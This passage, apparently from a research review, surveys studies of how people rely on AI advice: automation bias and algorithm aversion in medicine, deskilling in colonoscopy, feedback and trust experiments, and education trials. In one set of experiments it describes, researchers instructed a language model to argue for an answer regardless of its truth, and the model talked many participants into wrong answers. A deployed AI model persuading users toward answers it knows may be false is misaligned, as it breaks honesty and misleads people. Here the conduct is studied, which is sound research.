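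Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 23 points lower on each. But every participant had access to some version of ChatGPT, so the gap combines harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. The trial doesn't show how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have done alone.

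*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

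Other studies do compare people with their own unaided work. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The extra misses with the AI are errors of omission, much like those in the simulator. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy to well below the unaided level.

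Wrong advice may mislead people whether it comes from an AI or a human. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The advice in these studies is also wrong far more often than most clinicians would tolerate in a working system. People can follow some bad advice and still do better with the system than without it. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

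### Trust and the acceptance of errors

The same person may be more vulnerable to automation bias in some cases than in others. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each made 30 diagnoses from patients' symptoms. In each case, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, chose again, learned the correct diagnosis, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

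The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor had first chosen a different answer from the AI's. Higher trust therefore went with accepting more advice, both correct and wrong, as expected if trust mainly changes how readily a person accepts any advice.

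The study was small, with 20 doctors recruited online, and it did not assign their levels of trust, so doctors who trusted the AI more may also have differed in skill or in the cases they had just seen. But Srinivasan and Thomason did randomly assign other participants to versions of the AI that responded to their trust. One version showed participants reasons why the recommendation might be wrong when their trust was high, which reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Another showed them reasons in its favour when their trust was low, which reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. Showing the same explanations all the time generally worked less well. A forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance.

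### Do warnings help?

A simpler remedy would be to tell users how the assistant works and where it fails. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, a study at the University of Tartu of 36 students in their last year of high school. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Each student then tried to solve eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong, and Puppart and Aru had picked ones that looked trustworthy at first.

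The students adopted 52.1% of the incorrect recommendations. Those who had read the full text adopted somewhat fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The students who had read the full text also rejected nearly twice as many correct recommendations as the other group. The last two rows of the table show the signal-detection measures calculated from the group averages.

| | General introduction | Full literacy text |
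|---|---|---|
| Incorrect recommendations adopted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Acceptance threshold, *c* | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The text seems to have made the students warier without making them better at spotting errors. The fall in *d′* could easily be due to chance, since each student saw only four recommendations of each kind, but there is no hint of an improvement. Similarly, students who took more time over incorrect recommendations rejected more of them, and the same was true for correct recommendations.

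The students rejected incorrect recommendations 69 times but went on to solve the puzzle in only 22 of those cases. Many of them may not have understood the puzzles well enough to check the advice, and a text about chatbots could not change that.

The experiment tested one short text, which students read for about four minutes on average. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had read it in under 30 seconds. They cite earlier experiments in which brief warnings reduced over-reliance on other AI systems. The trial of physicians in Pakistan is also weak evidence against training. Sánchez notes that every physician in it had taken the 20-hour course, so we don't know how untrained physicians would have done.

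### Confidence displays

A system can show how likely each answer is to be right instead of giving a general warning. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people followed an AI more often when it displayed high confidence, so their reliance matched its accuracy more closely. But their final decisions were no more accurate, because they had little knowledge that the model lacked and could seldom give a better answer when its confidence was low.

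This approach depends on the displayed confidence being well calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues tested miscalibrated displays in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence* (2024). Overstated confidence led people to accept more wrong advice, and understated confidence led them to reject more correct advice. Participants had trouble noticing the miscalibration. When told about it, they trusted the AI less and rejected so much of its advice that their decisions did not improve.

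Srinivasan and Thomason also compared honest and inflated displays of an AI's confidence, with lay people answering school science questions. In the honest version, the AI was right about as often as its stated confidence implied. In the inflated version, answers shown with 95% confidence were right only about 80% of the time on average. The inflated version produced more moments of low trust, probably because participants learned the correct answer after every question and could see when the AI was wrong. The AI was also less accurate overall in the inflated version, at 64% compared with 71%, so the loss of trust may have had little to do with the display.

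Chat assistants usually don't state their confidence as a percentage, so users have to judge it from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Changing an assistant's style may therefore change its users' calibration even if the assistant's accuracy stays the same.

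### Algorithm aversion

Researchers study automation bias by planting wrong advice and counting how often people follow it. People also reject good advice, a tendency Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

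Clinicians in the four studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed were more prone to this than to automation bias. The analysis covers about 15,000 decisions by a reported 330 clinicians, although the group sizes given for the four studies add up to 314. The clinicians read knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. They followed the two-step protocol, and the AI advising them was right 70–80% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI in all but the X-ray study.

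Campagner and colleagues scored automation bias with the odds ratio described earlier and used a similar ratio for keeping wrong answers despite correct advice. In both ratios, values above 1 mean that the harmful response was the more common one.

| Study | Clinicians | Misled by incorrect advice | Rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 12 | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
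| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All | | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Overall, clinicians who started with a wrong answer kept it about twice as often as they accepted the AI's correction. Those who started with a right answer kept it about five times as often as they switched to the AI's wrong one. These ratios largely reflect the endoscopy study, which supplied about 12,000 of the decisions.

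The radiologists who read knee scans seemed the least willing to switch to the AI's answer, which may have been reasonable. They were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, each would have been right in about half of the disagreements, and a radiologist who ignored the AI would have been almost as accurate as one who always followed it. Both would have been less accurate than a radiologist who could tell when to defer to the AI. The clinicians who read heart traces were right 56% of the time on their own, compared with 70% for the AI, and they were much more willing to switch.

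Doctors may also underuse good advice from chatbots. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions. Goh and colleagues did not test either explanation.

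So the medical evidence gives no general reason to think that users trust AI too much. A warning that makes chatbot users more sceptical could help the Tartu students on some puzzles but harm the radiologists' patients.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Bainbridge also worried about what people can do once the machine is gone. The best-known evidence on this for AI comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. A common measure of doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

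Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then used it on some examination dates but not others. Budzyń's team compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

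This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the centres' caseload had risen from 795 to 1,382, which could have left the doctors tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that the patients differed before and after. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men were more likely to have adenomas, so this change can't explain the result.

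Using detection software could plausibly cause a real decline. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used it. Someone used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly without the software. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, though this could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, so any harm may have been mostly to the detection of less dangerous growths.

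A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

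| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed clearly from its rate before the AI was introduced. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a small decline, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69. Individually, six of the 13 doctors did worse after the AI than before it, five did better and two stayed the same.

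Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when their unassisted work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling could be a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with the software than without it, may never have depended on it enough to lose skill. The trials also used different software and counted different growths.

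Doctors' skills may even improve. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors. Those with high detection rates at the start kept getting better at unassisted examinations, while those with low rates did not clearly change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later got better results. But doctors also learn from ordinary practice over such long periods, and neither study randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

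Fear of deskilling goes beyond what this evidence shows. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured concern. To estimate their own decline accurately, workers would need to be tested without the AI.

### From one session to several months

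Apart from the colonoscopy studies, nearly all of these experiments tested each person in a single session or over a short series of cases. They can show that people follow bad advice under certain conditions, but not whether the same people would follow it more or less often six months later.

The frequency of errors in these experiments also makes their results hard to extrapolate. ChatGPT was wrong on half of the Tartu puzzles, and the suggestions for mammograms were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. A bookkeeper who asks 100 questions a month of an assistant that errs 1% of the time will encounter about one error a month. She has far fewer errors to learn from than the people in these experiments, and Parasuraman and Manzey would expect long runs of correct answers to make her stop checking. She may also never find out about the error, whereas the doctors in *Adjust for Trust* learned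 the correct diagnosis within moments and could revise their trust before the next case.

The colonoscopy studies cover months or years, but they measure detection rates, not what the doctors believed about themselves or the software, so they can't show whether a doctor whose unassisted rate fell was aware of it.

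## Does experience improve users' judgement?

After months with an assistant, a user has read many of its answers but may have learned only occasionally whether they were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how much this matters. The experiments gave people some experience with an advisor and varied whether they learned the correct answers along the way.

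### Four experiments on feedback

Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard, and students got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct. Participants knew only that the advisor might sometimes be wrong.

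The advisor's track record over the first four conversations varied by participant group. It was right in all four, in two or in none. In every group it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded who switched to its answer.

- **Experiment 1** (123 students): participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about.
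- **Experiment 2** (128 students): the procedure was the same, but without feedback.
- **Experiment 3** (420 students): the researchers decided at random who got feedback. The fifth question was the one the student had been most confidently right about, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. About half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint.
- **Experiment 4** (263 people recruited online): everyone got feedback, and the advisor was either a model or another participant.

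The table shows how many people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth round.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, model | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, model | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 3, hint | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3, hint | No | 19% | | 16% |
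| 4, model | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

With feedback, students in Experiment 3 followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed it 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Experiment 2, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Students in Experiment 3 were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, so feedback very probably caused the difference between the two groups.

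Feedback had a similar effect on students who saw only hints. They had no arguments to weigh and no rapport with the model, so they had probably just learned how reliable its answers were. Conversation made the model more persuasive regardless of how accurate it had been.

Experience with a mixed record lowered people's reliance on the model more than experience with a perfect record raised it. In Experiment 4, 83% of people switched to the model's answer the first time they disagreed with it, before it had any record, compared with 50% for a human advisor. A perfect record raised the model's rate only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance, while a mixed record lowered it to 55%. A fairer comparison for the perfect record, in which the model was right equally often at the start and the end, showed a clearer rise, from 74% to 90%.

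### Judging the advisor and judging the advice

People who learn how reliable an advisor is may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. In the fifth round of Experiment 1, participants switched to the model's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a *d′* of about −0.2, so they showed no sign of telling right answers from wrong ones. In Experiment 4, where people had felt surer of their own answers, the figures were 78% and 63%, a *d′* of 0.44. They did better with human advisors, at 65% and 33%, a *d′* of 0.83. Those advisors were least persuasive when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected.

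Four rounds of feedback therefore seem to have mostly changed how readily people accepted that advisor's answers. This left them vulnerable when a good advisor made a mistake. In Experiment 1, participants whose model had been right four times accepted its fifth answer 96% of the time when that answer was wrong.

Their decision to follow the model may have been reasonable. In Experiment 3, the students who followed a model with a perfect record gave up a right answer in which they had been about 95% confident. By the outcome standard, all of them over-relied. But they had just seen the model get four out of four questions right and themselves get two out of four wrong on questions where they had felt sure. Suppose a student starts by treating every accuracy rate as equally likely. After *s* right answers in *n* tries, the best estimate of accuracy is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 5/6 for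 the model and 1/2 for the student. When the two disagree on a two-choice question, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the odds are 5/6 × 1/2 to 1/6 × 1/2, or five to one in the model's favour. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was expected to do better, and by that standard switching was appropriate.

The same calculation gives odds of five to one against a model being right after it has been wrong four times. In Experiment 3, 21% of students with feedback still followed such a model, and in Experiment 1, where they had felt unsure about the last question, 61% did. So feedback improved people's reliance, but much of it remained unjustified.

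The sum also shows that the feedback taught students about both the model and their own overconfidence. Jones and colleagues did not vary these two lessons separately, so part of the effect may have come from students losing confidence in themselves.

Without feedback, people sometimes resisted a model's wrong answer but didn't trust the model less for it. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, students who got no feedback switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation they followed the model that had always been wrong about as readily as the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

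People's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour. In Experiment 2, people said the model that had always been right made fewer errors than the other two, but they relied on all three equally. In Experiment 1, people rated the model that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still followed it. A researcher who only asked users about the assistant's accuracy could therefore report an improvement that had not changed users' behaviour.

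Confidence in their own answer was the main thing that helped people resist false ones. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, participants who were 50% confident were almost as easy to talk into a false answer as into a true one. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 percentage points in favour of true answers. But people usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of. Participants who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to mislead, although those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to mislead.

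### Which everyday tasks supply feedback?

In these experiments, everyone who got feedback learned the correct answer within moments and had no reason to doubt it. Jones and colleagues think this is rare in ordinary use. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. The outcome of a job application or a business decision depends on many things besides the advice, and many questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend are never settled. The bookkeeper would get quick feedback on some of her work, and slower feedback or none on the rest.

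| Task | How she could learn whether the assistant was right | When |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | The total matches a figure she already has | Seconds |
| Instructions for the accounting software | The menu item is there, and the report prints | Minutes |
| Payroll calculation | An employee complains about their pay | Weeks, if at all |
| Tax rule in a letter to a client | The tax authority objects | Months or years, if at all |
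| Whether to take on a difficult client | The client turns out well or badly, for many possible reasons | Months or years |
| Wording of a tactful reminder | The client pays, or doesn't, for many possible reasons | Days or weeks |

She could therefore become well calibrated about the assistant's formulas while learning almost nothing about how reliable it is on tax rules. She might also trust it on tax rules because she has seen it do well on formulas.

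Even quick feedback can mislead if it doesn't reveal every error. A formula may give the right total this month and fail in the first month with a refund. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of a payroll clerk's 100 questions right, and she discovers only half of its 20 errors. She will conclude that it is right 90% of the time. If she keeps missing half the errors, another thousand questions will make her more confident in that estimate without making it more accurate. Her own choices also affect how much feedback she gets. If she stops checking the assistant's answers, she loses her best source of feedback, and if she rejects an answer, she may never learn that it was right.

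She would also need far more than four rounds. It is easy to tell an advisor that is always right from one that is always wrong, but deployed assistants fall between the two. To tell reliably whether an assistant is right 90% or 80% of the time on one kind of question, she would need to check roughly 100 answers of that kind.

Jones and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that feedback can change reliance within about an hour, but much weaker evidence about how often people follow bad advice in daily life. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and each advisor had instructions to win the argument. The model changed people's minds far more than in most similar studies, partly because it always disagreed with them at the end. The experiments also tested only perfect feedback or none, while the feedback in most work is somewhere in between.

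### Weeks and months of use

A few researchers have followed people beyond a single session. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran six studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness over three sessions, with advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The estimates participants gave before seeing the advice became more similar to the AI's over time.

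An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022), describes two such experiments. In these, 257 business students rated 30 companies on a 20-step scale over about two months, with bonuses for good performance. For each company, they gave an estimate, saw the AI's, and decided whether to revise their own. They saw only their overall accuracy, at the end of each session of ten companies.

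The students revised their estimates after seeing the AI's in only about a third of cases (2,520 of 7,710), and those who moved further towards the AI's estimate were more accurate. They were more likely to revise when the gap between the two estimates was larger, but they closed a smaller share of it. With experience, their first estimates moved towards the AI's only if they had not seen the company's rating from the previous year. Lee and colleagues found that the gap grew among students who had seen it.

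*The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), the researchers' own summary of the six later studies, reports that both accuracy and dependence on the AI rose over the sessions, though most people still settled somewhere between their own estimate and the AI's. This looks like under-reliance that shrinks with practice. It is some of the better evidence that weeks of experience can help, because the studies had incentives, real company data and many decisions per person.

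But the AI was the better judge throughout, so participants would have improved just by becoming more compliant, without learning to tell good advice from bad. Everyone in the 2022 experiments also had an AI, so the students may have been learning to rate companies rather than learning about the AI. If their estimates and the AI's were both getting closer to the truth, they would also have been getting closer to each other.

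The drift in first estimates also complicates scoring. RAIR, RSR and most other measures in the two-step protocol treat the first answer as what the person would have said alone. If that answer moves towards the AI's over two months, users will disagree with the AI less often, and their scores will be based on a shrinking and changing set of cases. Von Felten and colleagues suspected this in their diagnosis study. A researcher could check by asking some questions without any advice and seeing whether users now repeat the AI's typical mistakes.

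*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation from Eindhoven University of Technology, looks at what happens when an AI's performance changes. In one study, people planned deliveries with an AI's help in four sessions over two weeks, while its performance varied. Across the dissertation's studies, trust and reliance were related but developed differently over time. Some early experiences led people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a while. Growing familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, so their trust could recover after a mistake. The dissertation notes that this recovery is not always appropriate.

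Trust can also be slow to recover. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. A few confident wrong answers damaged people's trust, which took a long time to return, and they did worse in the game as a result. This matters when a product's model changes. If the bookkeeper's assistant handles payroll badly in March and the developer fixes it in April, she may keep rejecting good answers for months.

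Both sources give better evidence of cause and effect than a survey can, because researchers controlled the AI's errors. But people have little time to form habits when they use an assistant for two weeks or for one game.

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* reports interviews with logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), the experts had come to trust the system although they knew its imperfections. Their trust could reflect good calibration or resignation. Interviews can show how people explain their trust, but nobody can tell whether the experts' view of the system was accurate without a record of its errors.

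### Surveys over time

A larger study suggests that people may become less willing to hand tasks to AI as they get used to it. *From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt) surveyed a panel of Americans about their favourite AI assistant six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. Participants rated how useful and how creepy they found the assistant, how much they trusted it, and whether they meant to delegate particular tasks to it.

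WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a podcast summary, gives results from what appears to be the same panel. Over the ten months, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was greatest for personal activities, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

WRKdefined describes this as a process of calibration, but these results can't establish that. The survey measured willingness to delegate, which is an attitude, and did not record how accurate the assistants were on the tasks people had in mind. People's judgement improved if they stopped wanting help with tasks the AI did badly, but got worse if those were tasks it did well. They may also have come to prefer writing their own birthday messages for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

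The panel also shrank from 1,007 people to 434. Ehrhardt compares people with their own average over time, which removes stable differences between those who stayed and those who left, but this can't show how the 573 who left would have changed. The assistants also changed during those months, and there was no comparison group. Still, a panel of this size provides some evidence against the idea that familiarity always makes people more eager to delegate.

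Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Unlike the American panel, their survey also included problems to solve, from a simple percentage to an optimisation with constraints. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% in the first survey to 95.7% in the third. The share of people whose routine was to think, then search the internet, then ask ChatGPT, then work further on the result rose from 14.3% to 39.1%.

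The samples had 21, 36 and 23 people, so the second of these increases was from three people to nine. Some people left between surveys and others joined, so the figures may reflect different people and not a change in anyone's habits. Hümmer and colleagues had no control group and ran no significance tests. The study, which they call a pilot, is useful for trying out questions for a larger study, but it can't show that six months of use changed anybody's judgement.

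### Do users know how well they are doing?

All of these studies examine how people judge the assistant. Fewer studies have tracked how users judge themselves over time, and most of the evidence on self-judgement comes from single sessions.

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues described earlier, people who solved logic problems with a language model beat a baseline from people who had taken the test elsewhere, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about how AI works were more confident but less accurate in judging their performance, which suggests that familiarity with the technology may not fix the problem. People often overestimate themselves without AI too, so the experiment does not show how much of the four-point overestimate the model caused.

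Jones and colleagues' data allow a before-and-after comparison. They treated a confidence of 0% as a pure guess between two answers and 100% as certainty, so a confidence of *c* implies a (1 + *c*)/2 chance of being right. The table compares that implied chance with people's accuracy on the fifth question.

| | Implied chance of being right | Actually right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, before the conversation | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
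| Experiment 1, after | 88% | 47% | 41 points |
| Experiment 4, before | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Experiment 4, after | 89% | 61% | 28 points |

In Experiment 1, people went from unsure to nearly certain without becoming any more accurate. In Experiment 4, which includes people with human advisors, they started out sure of answers that were wrong half the time, and the conversation made them more accurate and a little less confident. They finished with almost the same confidence in both experiments. An assistant may therefore harm users' self-assessment most on questions where they know they are unsure.

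The researchers chose these questions to produce this mix of right and wrong answers, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to ordinary work. The direction of the change in Experiment 1 is still worrying, because a bookkeeper who is unsure about a rule will usually look it up, but probably won't if a conversation has made them sure of it.

Overconfidence is a different problem from a weak link between confidence and accuracy. Someone who overrates every answer by 20 points can still use her confidence to decide which answers to check first. The evidence on whether AI advice weakens that link is mixed. Among Jones and colleagues' participants, the link was already too weak for advice to weaken it much. Before any advice, they were right on only 55% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, compared with about half overall. Steyvers and colleagues' results, described earlier,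 suggest that the link also depends on how well the assistant's wording reflects its internal confidence.

The German pilot suggests that people overestimate their accuracy on hard problems. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the simplest problem to 47.8% on the most complex. About 82% of people thought their solution to the most complex problem was correct, 34.6 percentage points more than the share who were right. Only about 69% thought they could prove it, so some people believed their answer while doubting that they could verify it.

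These percentages come from very few people and may not all describe the same people, because Hümmer and colleagues asked only those who had used ChatGPT whether they thought the solution was correct. The first three accuracy figures are consistent with a group of 21 and the last with a group of 23, so the figures showing a decline across the four problems may also come from different groups.

People can also misjudge how much they will rely on AI. Participants in one study predicted that they would use it on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%. The extra use may have been helpful, so it doesn't by itself show over-reliance. But the gap suggests that researchers should record what users do instead of asking them to predict it. Other self-reports need the same caution, such as programmers' estimates of how much time AI saves them and students' impressions of how much they have learned.

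More practice doesn't necessarily make people better at the task itself. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites a study by Riedl and Bogert that tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they engaged with the feedback. Chess players at least have a rating that measures how well they play without help.

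Most office workers get no regular feedback on how well they would do without an assistant. When a bookkeeper's accounts balance, she learns that she and the assistant together got them right. With enough such results, she could become well calibrated about her assisted work. But if the share of accounts she can reconcile alone has fallen from nine in ten to six in ten, she won't find out until the assistant is unavailable or someone asks her to try without it.

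## What have deployments in education found?

Unlike most office workers, students find out what they can do alone when they sit an exam without the assistant. If a school also keeps marks for work done with it, researchers can compare the two. Before the exam is marked, they can also ask students how well they think they did. Because schools teach the same material to several classes at once, researchers can randomly choose which classes get an assistant.

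A student who does badly may never have learned the skill, though, whereas the doctors in the colonoscopy studies already had a skill they might lose. Exams also don't usually test whether students can tell when the assistant is wrong.

### Practice scores and exam scores

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani et al. (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, then students worked on practice problems and sat a closed-book exam. Every exam problem resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

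The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the help available during practice. One group had its textbook and notes. Another also had an open chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a guided tutor that used the same model, but teachers wrote the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes for it to use. It was instructed to give hints and never the full answer.

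The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for factors such as students' earlier grades. The scores come from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than students with only books, and students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while the guided-tutor group scored about the same as the books-only group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the open chatbot was helping.

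The 17% drop is 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 10 points. A simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers planned in advance, gave a drop of 3.5 points, or 11%. The harm is therefore fairly well established, but its size is uncertain.

Practice scores also gave a false impression of which students needed help. Both tools narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but Bastani and colleagues did not find that the gap narrowed on the exam.

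Renda's *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas* describes a trial at Bocconi University in Milan that measured only students' assisted work. The 1,053 first-year students proposed ways to promote the university's merchandise to alumni. Each had ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. Graders marked the proposals from 1 to 5. The average was 2.09 in the group with neither, and access to ChatGPT raised it by about 0.86 points.

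Those students had ChatGPT while they did the graded work, so the result measures what they could produce with it rather than what they learned. OpenAI collaborated on the trial, and its own account, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), similarly acknowledges that a finished answer gives a teacher weaker evidence of a student's understanding when AI can help to polish it. The grades also missed the main effect of the reasoning training, which led students to propose a wider range of ideas but did not raise their scores.

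### Why did the exam scores fall?

The open chatbot could have harmed the Turkish students by teaching them wrong methods, or by letting them copy answers instead of practising. It made enough mistakes to mislead them. When the researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic error in 8%.

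Bastani and colleagues found plenty of signs that students copied from the chatbot. In the first session, 67% of students' opening messages just repeated the question or asked for the answer, and in the fourth, 62% still did. The researchers found no clear sign that the chatbot's wrong methods misled students, which should have made them do worst on the exam problems that matched the ones the chatbot got wrong.

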